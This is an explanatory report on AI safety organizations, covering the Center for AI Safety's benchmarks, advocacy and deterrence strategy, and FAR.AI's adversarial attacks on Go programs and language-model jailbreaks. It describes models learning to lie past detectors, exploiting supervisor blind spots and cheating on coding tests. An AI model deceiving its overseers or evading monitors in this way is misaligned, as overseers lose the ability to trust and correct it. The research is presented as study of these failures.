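One objection is that Hendrycks's best-known benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, helped capability research. The center itself treats them as capability benchmarks, including both among the 12 tests behind the capability score. Ren and colleagues also described a benchmark as an "implicit competition for model development," and AI companies competed on both.

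MATH gave AI companies 7,500 problems to train on as well as a target. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought companies were using the problems, since collecting their own would probably cost several million dollars. He considered this fair because that is what a training set is for, but by his estimate, a safety researcher had given AI companies training material worth millions of dollars.

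When the interviewer asked about a benchmark maker's responsibility for the direction of the field, Hendrycks replied that some scores ought to stay low. His example was a planned test of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work on viruses. He added that people had not thought much about the ethics of benchmarks because chatbots could do little harm, and that this would change with AI agents, which act on their own. His answer was about future benchmarks and didn't address the effects MMLU and MATH had already had.

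Elsewhere in the interview, he made a better case for measuring capability. He argued that academics tended to understate what language models could do, which was one reason ChatGPT took the world by surprise. He also argued that if governments ever wanted to limit how fast AI improves, they would need tests hard enough to measure it.

This defense is fairly convincing for MMLU, because other researchers were releasing new language benchmarks every few months and companies would probably have soon found another broad exam to compete on. It is weaker for MATH, because measuring mathematical ability did not require releasing thousands of training problems. Both benchmarks came out before the 2022 posts that warned against raising capability, and the center has kept building capability tests since.

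### From exam questions to paid work

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the center's successor to MMLU, built with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Hendrycks had found it hard to get large numbers of questions from a few specialists, so the organizers asked many specialists for one or two each. He expected prizes to total between $500,000 and $1 million. A question qualified only if existing models and other experts found it difficult. The organizers planned to keep some questions private to catch companies that trained on the test.

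The first version of the exam had 3,000 questions across dozens of subjects, some with images. It combined multiple-choice questions with short-answer questions, which are much harder to guess. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper that uses the exam in work on improving AI agents, describes a later version with 2,500 questions. Hendrycks wanted models to score between zero and 10% at first, and when he announced the plan he did not know whether they would take months or years to master the exam. The organizers designed it to be the last broad academic exam with fixed answers that anyone would need to write for AI.

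An exam of this kind measures a model's knowledge but not its ability to finish a job. For the Remote Labor Index, also built with Scale AI, the center gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Newer agents have scored much higher.

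The index mostly informs people outside the laboratories, such as workers and governments who want to know how soon AI could take over paid work. In that respect it resembles the center's public advocacy, including its 2023 statement on extinction risk. Any company that wants to sell AI labor also has good reason to pursue a high score on the index, so the objection to MMLU applies here too.

The center also pays other people to write benchmarks. Its *Work overview* lists SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new tests of AI risks.

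### Measuring whether AI systems are doing well

In April 2026 the center applied its methods to models' expressions of pleasure and distress. *AI Wellbeing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, examines whether these expressions follow any consistent pattern. The paper studies "functional wellbeing," which means that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything.

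Ren and colleagues measured functional wellbeing in several independent ways and found that the measures agreed more closely in larger models. They located a zero point between good and bad experiences, and found that models tried to end bad experiences when given the chance. Insults and attempts to get around a model's safety rules lowered its functional wellbeing, while kindness and creative work raised it. They also designed inputs called "euphorics" that raised a model's functional wellbeing without reducing its capabilities. Four years earlier, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* had recommended that safety researchers check both a method's intended effect and its effect on capabilities.

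Agreement among the measures is good evidence that the models behave consistently, but not that they feel anything. A model that has learned from human writing how people respond to insults and kindness might show the same pattern. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of research on this question, notes that Ren and colleagues define one of their main measures as capturing the "felt" quality of an experience but take no position on whether models have conscious experience.

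The center's interest in the subject predates the paper. In 2023 it hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months, and the 21 papers they wrote included work on the moral status of AI agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), two philosophers with ties to the center, went further than Ren and colleagues in a separate paper with the same main title, *AI Wellbeing*. They argued that some language-based agents already have wellbeing, and that wellbeing does not require consciousness.

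The 2026 paper departs from the center's original purpose by considering harm to AI systems as well as harm from them. It also raises a misuse problem that MMLU did not, because the method for making euphorics can be reversed to minimize a model's functional wellbeing. Ren and colleagues warned against trying this without strong support from the research community.

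## Center for AI Safety: advocacy and policy

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Until then, the center had mostly addressed other researchers.

### The extinction statement

The center gathered signatures through personal contacts. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the center first shared the statement with a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The statement then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center verified signatures by email or personal contact, and more than 350 people had signed by publication.

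The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The Berkeley signatories included Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, who was one of Dan Hendrycks's doctoral advisors.

Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Over 1,000 people signed it, but few were from the leading AI companies. The center's one-sentence statement proposed no remedy. Hendrycks told Roose that listing 30 interventions would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite people who disagreed about the details. Company leaders could also sign it without agreeing to change anything they were doing.

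The stated aims of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* were to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others took those risks seriously. It probably achieved both. The center's *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, reports that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, responded directly to the statement and that the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her annual address.

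That shows politicians noticed the statement, but not that it changed a policy. Earlier in May, the three chief executives had already met President Biden to discuss regulation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate to regulate AI. The center did advise the British task force preparing the science track of the UK AI Safety Summit that year, and it helped start a $20 million grant fund at the US National Science Foundation.

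Critics suspected the companies of wanting regulation that would burden smaller competitors. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that most signatories were academics, who had no such motive. Another thought professors might have signed because focusing on extinction let them avoid dealing with harms they were contributing to now.

### A separate organization for lobbying

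The center could publish the statement itself because the statement did not support or oppose any particular law, and so was not lobbying. Under US tax law, a charity that takes tax-deductible donations may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work, and may not support candidates for office at all.

Many charities choose to have their lobbying limited by a spending formula instead of the vague word "substantial." They may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. A charity with a budget of $10 million could spend $650,000 ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $425,000).

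The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a separate nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. It can spend without limit on lobbying that serves its purpose, but its donors get no tax deduction. A charity and its action fund can share leaders and goals if they keep their money and records separate. Many American advocacy groups use this arrangement, though it is unusual for a machine learning laboratory.

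### SB 1047 and SB 53

The Action Fund's best-known effort was SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The fund was one of its three sponsors, along with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or helps write a bill and argues for it.

The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than $10^{26}$ calculations. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the models down.

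Professors at the two universities disagreed about the bill. Russell signed a letter of support with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that the bill would hurt academic research and open-source software, because the original developer could be liable for what other people did with a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Hendrycks was advising Musk's company xAI at the time.

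Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and the legislature made several of them. One removed the state's power to sue a developer over poor safety practices when no harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and so could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller models. He then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Carnegie Endowment head Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a group advising on a new approach. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, and Wiener wrote much of what it recommended into SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

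| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Developers covered | Those whose models pass the cost and computing thresholds | Those whose models pass the computing threshold, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |

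The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. The new law came out of the debate that SB 1047 started and kept some of that bill's provisions, including whistleblower protections, but dropped those that would have constrained developers most.

### Advising xAI and Scale AI

Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI when Musk launched it in July 2023. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he had predicted in a 2021 forum post, while a doctoral student, that Musk would return to AI safety in 2023. He also became an adviser to Scale AI in late 2024.

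*Dan Hendrycks*, an unsigned online profile, calls Hendrycks a "paid" adviser to xAI. His pay was one dollar and he held no shares, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025). He gave up his stake in Gray Swan AI, which sells AI safety testing, after opponents of SB 1047 called the stake a conflict of interest.

Giving up the money removed Hendrycks's most obvious conflict of interest, but an adviser's name can still be useful to a company. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Hendrycks replied publicly that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results, so outsiders could not verify his claim. He may have persuaded xAI to run tests it would otherwise have skipped, but there is no public record of what he recommended.

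### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025 Hendrycks moved from company safety to military strategy. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. It deals with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, and its central argument is about deterrence:

1. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate every other state, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
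2. Rival states would therefore want to stop it in either case.
3. They would have the means to do so. They could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers.
4. Since every state can foresee this, none gains much by racing ahead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They thought it already described the world fairly well, and that governments should make it more stable, for example by building data centers far from cities. They also wanted governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and to make more chips at home. They rejected a secret American crash program because they thought it would provoke China, and they doubted that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium.

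A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on detection. Suppose a state values success at $V$ and loses $C$ if rivals sabotage its project, which they manage with probability $p$. Racing has a positive expected payoff when $(1-p)V > pC$, so deterrence requires

$$p > \frac{V}{V+C}.$$

If a state values success at nine times what it would lose from sabotage, rivals need a better than 90% chance of stopping the project in time. The danger of losing control of its own system lowers the value of success, $V$, only if the state's leaders believe in that danger.

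The main published criticism is that rivals could not be this reliable. RAND Corporation analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the paper came out. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the feared event, based on intelligence about a rival's software, and a mistake could start a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, added that the last steps to superintelligence might go too fast for rivals to react, so they would need to agree on an earlier red line.

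*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that large data centers are hard to hide and that AI companies are bad at keeping secrets from foreign spies. A rival would therefore plausibly know where a project was, but it is much less certain that the rival would know how close the project was to succeeding.

### The call for a pause

On November 18, 2026, Hendrycks said at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, that he wanted the government to stop the largest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the moderator told the audience Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier.

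The pause Hendrycks described would have no end date. It would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the time making them more reliable, fixing security flaws and helping to protect critical infrastructure. He thought politicians had learned from the midterm elections how strongly voters felt about AI.

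He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules but that companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention." California's record partly supports him. Three of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, and the law that followed, SB 53, was much weaker. But Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." Enforcement might not require that at first, because the largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialized chips that few companies can buy, and inspectors could watch a modest number of buildings. Felix Choussat argued similarly in the online magazine AI Frontiers that the US and China could give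 auditors full access to each other's main AI companies.

Hodak's objection is more serious for an indefinite pause than for a six-month one, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would gradually stop working. The government would then have to lower the limit and inspect more and more computers, or restrict the research itself.

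China is the other difficulty. Amodei and Altman both called for slower development in September, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the US should pause only if China does too. He put the chances at "very low" but added "we should try." Hendrycks had expressed doubt in his own 2025 paper that states would keep to a moratorium.

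### The MisAnthropic Statement

On the day of the panel, a group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacks Anthropic, whose shares were about to start trading. The statement accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had signed the center's extinction statement in 2023.

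The Center for AI Safety had a larger part in the statement than its announcement suggests. The announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the center "joined" a coalition, but Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center organized the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to the center.

As in 2023, the text was short and proposed no specific law, so people with opposite aims could sign it. The roughly 90 signatories include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up.

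The center made three main charges, and they are not equally strong:

- *Racing.* AI company leaders usually reply that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, a post by MIRI's president Nate Soares, who signed the statement, accepts that this is a hard moral question. Soares argues that anyone who takes this position has an even greater duty to try to end the race.
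- *Weaker promises.* Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a commitment to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, recounts that the company dropped the commitment in February 2026 and replaced it with goals it grades itself on. This charge is the best supported.
- *Lobbying.* Anthropic did get SB 1047 weakened, but it then spoke up for the bill and later endorsed SB 53. Its draft of a federal law, leaked in October 2026, divided observers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation.

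Anthropic had defended its record two months earlier, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives." City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had always been open about the risks and had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry." The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety policy, from which it had removed the promise to pause.

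The signatories singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to hold it to its own standard, but it doesn't make Anthropic more dangerous than its rivals. Hendrycks was also an awkward person to make the case, because he had advised one of those rivals for three years.

### Influence and scientific standing

Hendrycks's reputation for benchmarks such as MMLU seems to have helped him most with technology companies and their founders. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* mentions his influential benchmarks when introducing him as a 2023 fellow, and Schmidt, who co-founded that philanthropy, became his co-author two years later. Scale AI's chief executive was the other co-author, and the center was already working with the company on Humanity's Last Exam when Hendrycks began advising it.

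The benchmarks mattered less in the center's other advocacy and policy work. The extinction statement drew its authority from Hinton, Bengio and the company leaders. Both California bills used computing power and money, rather than benchmark scores, to decide which models to regulate. A researcher without a famous benchmark might have organized the same statement, but would probably have had more trouble getting it to the heads of three AI companies.

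There is some evidence that advocacy has not damaged the center's research. In late 2023, months after the extinction statement, its staff were helping OpenAI and Meta look for flaws in their models, and about 200 outside researchers were using its computing cluster. The cluster is free, however, which gave those researchers a good reason to overlook politics. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and six months later advertised its score on Humanity's Last Exam. The center's conference papers are weaker evidence, because reviewers don't see who wrote them.

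Different people signed the center's two statements. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Song all signed in 2023, but none is on the 2026 list. Six of the 2026 signatories hold Berkeley posts, but three are philosophers and one is a law professor. The only one of the six from an AI research center is Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of CHAI. Some of the missing researchers may not have been invited to sign, and others may have agreed with the center about AI risk but not about Anthropic.

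Hendrycks's own writing has also become more combative. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Five months earlier, his center had published a method for making AI models behave as though they were happier.

The greater risk is to the center's role as a neutral judge. Anyone can rerun a multiple-choice test to check the score without trusting its makers, but the Remote Labor Index relies on evaluators' judgment. Companies therefore have to trust the evaluators, and Anthropic now has a reason to distrust them.

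## FAR.AI: research on how AI systems fail under attack

Adam Gleave was a doctoral student at Berkeley while Dan Hendrycks was writing benchmarks there. Gleave's CV lists his doctorate as 2017 to 2022, so he may have finished a year earlier than CHAI reports. He trained one AI system to find situations in which another would fail. This tests adversarial robustness, or how well a system keeps working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. At FAR.AI he continued this research, first on programs that play Go and then on language models.

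### "Adversarial Policies"

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make an AI system fail just by behaving oddly in front of it. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, but attackers usually can't edit another system's inputs. A pedestrian who steps in front of a self-driving car, for example, can't alter individual pixels in its camera image.

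Gleave and his co-authors used games between pairs of simulated robots that other researchers had built and trained. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for winning) over at least 680 million time steps. The team stopped the runner from learning any further and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps.

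Freezing the runner made the attacker's task much simpler. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the present state $s$, the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$. If the victim always follows the same policy $\pi_\nu$, its behavior becomes part of the environment:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha) = T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The attacker then has an ordinary one-player problem, which standard reinforcement learning can solve without access to the victim's internal workings. Training an attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores, so a doctoral student could easily do it.

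The new blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position and never learned to stand up or block, yet the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal one.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time. Seeing the attacker's body was therefore making the runner fall. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, so odd behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner.

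Retraining the runner against the blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced a new blocker that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were not very skilled, so better training might have removed the weakness. To test this, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Russell and three other Berkeley researchers took part, and Gleave listed both Berkeley and the new nonprofit as his affiliations.

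In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure that explores how the game might continue. The more positions it searches before each move, the better it plays. It learned through self-play, meaning games against copies of itself.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker as follows:

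1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so that it doesn't simply imitate KataGo.
2. When it plans ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query the network but has no access to the numbers inside it.
3. It first faces an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version or one that searches more.

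The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that Go programs use. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, since people would have scored the same position as a win for KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another attacker against the patched program.

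This second attacker found what the researchers call the cyclic attack. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo's network typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

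| Positions KataGo searched per move | KataGo's strength | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About a top-100 European player | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Much stronger than the best humans | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Stronger still | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Far beyond the best humans | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so their margins of error are 11 to 12 points. More search clearly helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defense because searching 10 million positions per move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

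People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author, was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then played without computer help. *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, shows that he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. He also won a game after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more leading Go programs.

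The attacker is bad at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats the best players in the world. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice player, beat the attacker twice by wide margins.

This is possible because average and worst-case performance are different quantities. If $w(o)$ is KataGo's chance of beating opponent $o$, and $D$ is the usual range of opponents, then

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}[w(o)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_o w(o).$$

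Ordinary matches measure a Go program's average performance. Its win rate against an attacker trained to beat it is an upper bound on its worst-case win rate. For KataGo searching 4,096 positions, that bound is about 2.7%. The true figure could be lower, because someone might train a better attacker. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told *Scientific American* for the article "Can AI Be Superhuman?" that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases."

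### Three attempts at a defense

This kind of problem should be fairly easy to fix in Go. KataGo plays far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and even a novice can quickly learn to avoid the ring trap. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses.

Wu had already started on the first. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games began from positions containing rings, and the updated program learned to beat the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against the December 2023 version. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and 27% at 65,536. Another found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 positions. Wu added both attacks to KataGo's training.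 Another ring attack then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions.

The second defense was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the researchers retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but the final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.

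For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyzes the board starting from small neighborhoods and so might misjudge a large ring. An attacker still beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 positions, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Self-play is now a more likely explanation, since a program that trains only against itself may rarely face an opponent that exploits rings.

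Scientific American reported that the attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defenses. The first two figures come from games in which KataGo searched only 512 positions. That is enough for superhuman play, but the defenses were stronger when KataGo searched more positions.

Successful attackers needed as little as 5% of the computing used to train their victims, but the victims' total includes learning to play Go in the first place. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Fixing a known weakness takes little computing, but an attacker can then look for another. Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work.

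### Does the Go result apply to language models?

There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to language models. They learn largely from human writing, so they may not share KataGo's weakness if self-play caused it. The attackers also played huge numbers of games against a fixed version of KataGo, whereas an AI company can watch for attacks, ban users and update its model. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

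Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers can't solve the problem in Go, there is "little prospect" of soon fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. He is treating Go as an easier version of the same problem, which it may not be. The Go result is a counterexample to the idea that such weaknesses disappear once a system is capable enough, but it is weak evidence about any particular chatbot.

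Tests on language models are better evidence, and many have found serious weaknesses. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, describes a 2025 competition in which 1.8 million attacks exposed vulnerabilities across AI agents. FAR.AI tested 50 models that anyone can download and found every one vulnerable to some version of one known type of attack, according to its newsletter *The Deception Problem* (2026).

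In July 2026 FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It reported breaking those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave's 2024 prediction now looks too pessimistic for at least two companies. But new attacks could still break their safeguards. After its first round of retraining, KataGo also held up against the original attacker but lost to new ones.

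### Lie detectors

The Go research also raised a concern about using one AI system to supervise another. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the supervised system can earn high scores by exploiting any blind spots in its supervisor instead of doing its task. FAR.AI has since studied this problem with lie detectors.

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. A reviewer who misses a plausible lie may prefer it to the truth, which teaches the model to lie. Having an expert check every answer would cost too much, so FAR.AI's method, called SOLiD, uses experts selectively:

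1. Researchers train a detector on answers labeled truthful or deceptive. It is a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity halfway through its network.
2. The detector scores each answer in the training data. Suspicious answers go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheaper, less reliable reviewer.
3. The developer trains the model on the resulting judgments in the usual way.

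Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated reviewers in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. An undetected lie scores 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A reviewer chooses answer A over answer B with probability $e^{R_A}/(e^{R_A}+e^{R_B})$, where $R$ is the score. Reviewers therefore choose a lie over a truthful answer 73% of the time if the lie is undetected and 12% of the time if it is detected.

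If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie beats an honest response with average probability $0.73(1-t) + 0.12t$. This falls below half once $t$ passes about 38%, so even a mediocre detector makes the judgments favor honesty on average. But the model can still learn which kinds of lies get through. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) reported that over 80% of responses became deceptive with poor detectors.

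The main result of the 2026 study was that the method worked better on larger models. With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to 14% for one with 405 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues had been unsure whether it would, because larger models might have been better at exploiting the detector's mistakes. A second model family, Qwen, showed a similar but noisier trend.

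Still, 14% is high for a detector that misses only 1% of the lies in its data. Training probably steers the model toward the lies the detector misses, much as the Go attackers found positions that KataGo misjudged. *The Deception Problem* describes related experiments in which some models that learned to cheat on coding tests came to treat cheating as honest, while others learned to write convincing justifications for it. Combining high penalties for detected lies with limits on how far training could change the models kept them honest.

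The method's stated weakness is that the detector's training examples must resemble the data used to train the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried detectors trained on two other collections of examples, setting each to catch 90% of lies. These caught lies about as well as the matching detector but raised many more false alarms:

| Honest answers wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | Matching examples | Other examples |
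|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 3 | 37–140 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 19 | 430–670 |

An expert has to review each of these answers, so at the Qwen rates the method would save little money. The researchers also tried rejecting every flagged answer without expert review. That worked about as well when false alarms were rare, but a mismatched detector would reject many honest answers.

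The test conversations were also artificial. Each contained enough information to expose the lie, so a monitor that read the text would have done better than the detector. The study did not cover reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps that a monitor can also check. It shows that lie detection can improve as models get larger, but not whether it would catch lies that a careful reader would miss.

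### From research incubator to security tester

By December 2023, FAR.AI had published 13 papers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. Five of its 12 staff worked mainly on research. Three handled operations, including a shared office in Berkeley with about 40 members, and others worked on communications or ran the organization. FAR.AI called itself an "incubator and accelerator" for AI safety research.

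Gleave's doctoral subject had become one of FAR.AI's three research areas, alongside teaching AI systems human values and evaluating models. FAR.AI wanted a "science of robustness" that would let developers predict how much training a given level of reliability requires. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) explains this goal by comparing AI development with bridge building. Bridge engineers can calculate how much stress a part will bear before using it, but AI developers have to train a model and then see what breaks it.

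FAR.AI released 12 more papers in 2024, according to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024). It then worked more directly with AI companies and governments, and tested GPT-5 with OpenAI in 2025. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI said that its testing had led OpenAI and Google to fix problems in their models, that it had raised over $30 million, and that it would double its staff within 18 months. It also runs workshops for researchers, and in 2026 it brought over 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists to a conference in Washington.

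FAR.AI now calls itself an "AI security research and adoption non-profit." By adoption, it means getting companies and governments to use safety methods, through testing before release, advice and public rankings of models. This focus on security is closer to Gleave's doctoral work than its 2022 staffing service was.

FAR.AI's largest known government role is a contract with the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says FAR.AI will lead a group assessing whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SecureBio (2026), a partner in the group, confirmed this the next day. Both organizations stand to gain from the contract, but MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) had independently reported that the Commission was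 seeking bids for such work.

An earlier FAR.AI newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, described work "over the next year," but the February 2026 announcement gives a duration of three years. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here* lists this part of the tender at €1.8 million. Over three years, that would be €600,000 a year for six organizations, which is small compared with the $30 million FAR.AI had already raised. The contract probably matters more for the influence it gives FAR.AI, which will help the AI Office set the thresholds that guide its tests of AI models.

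## Transluce: a professor's laboratory for examining AI models

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce on October 23, 2024, with a founding letter and three demonstrations of software for examining language models. They wrote that even experts could not reliably predict how an AI system would behave after its release. They also argued that AI companies could not be the main judges of their own systems' safety, because they had commercial priorities.

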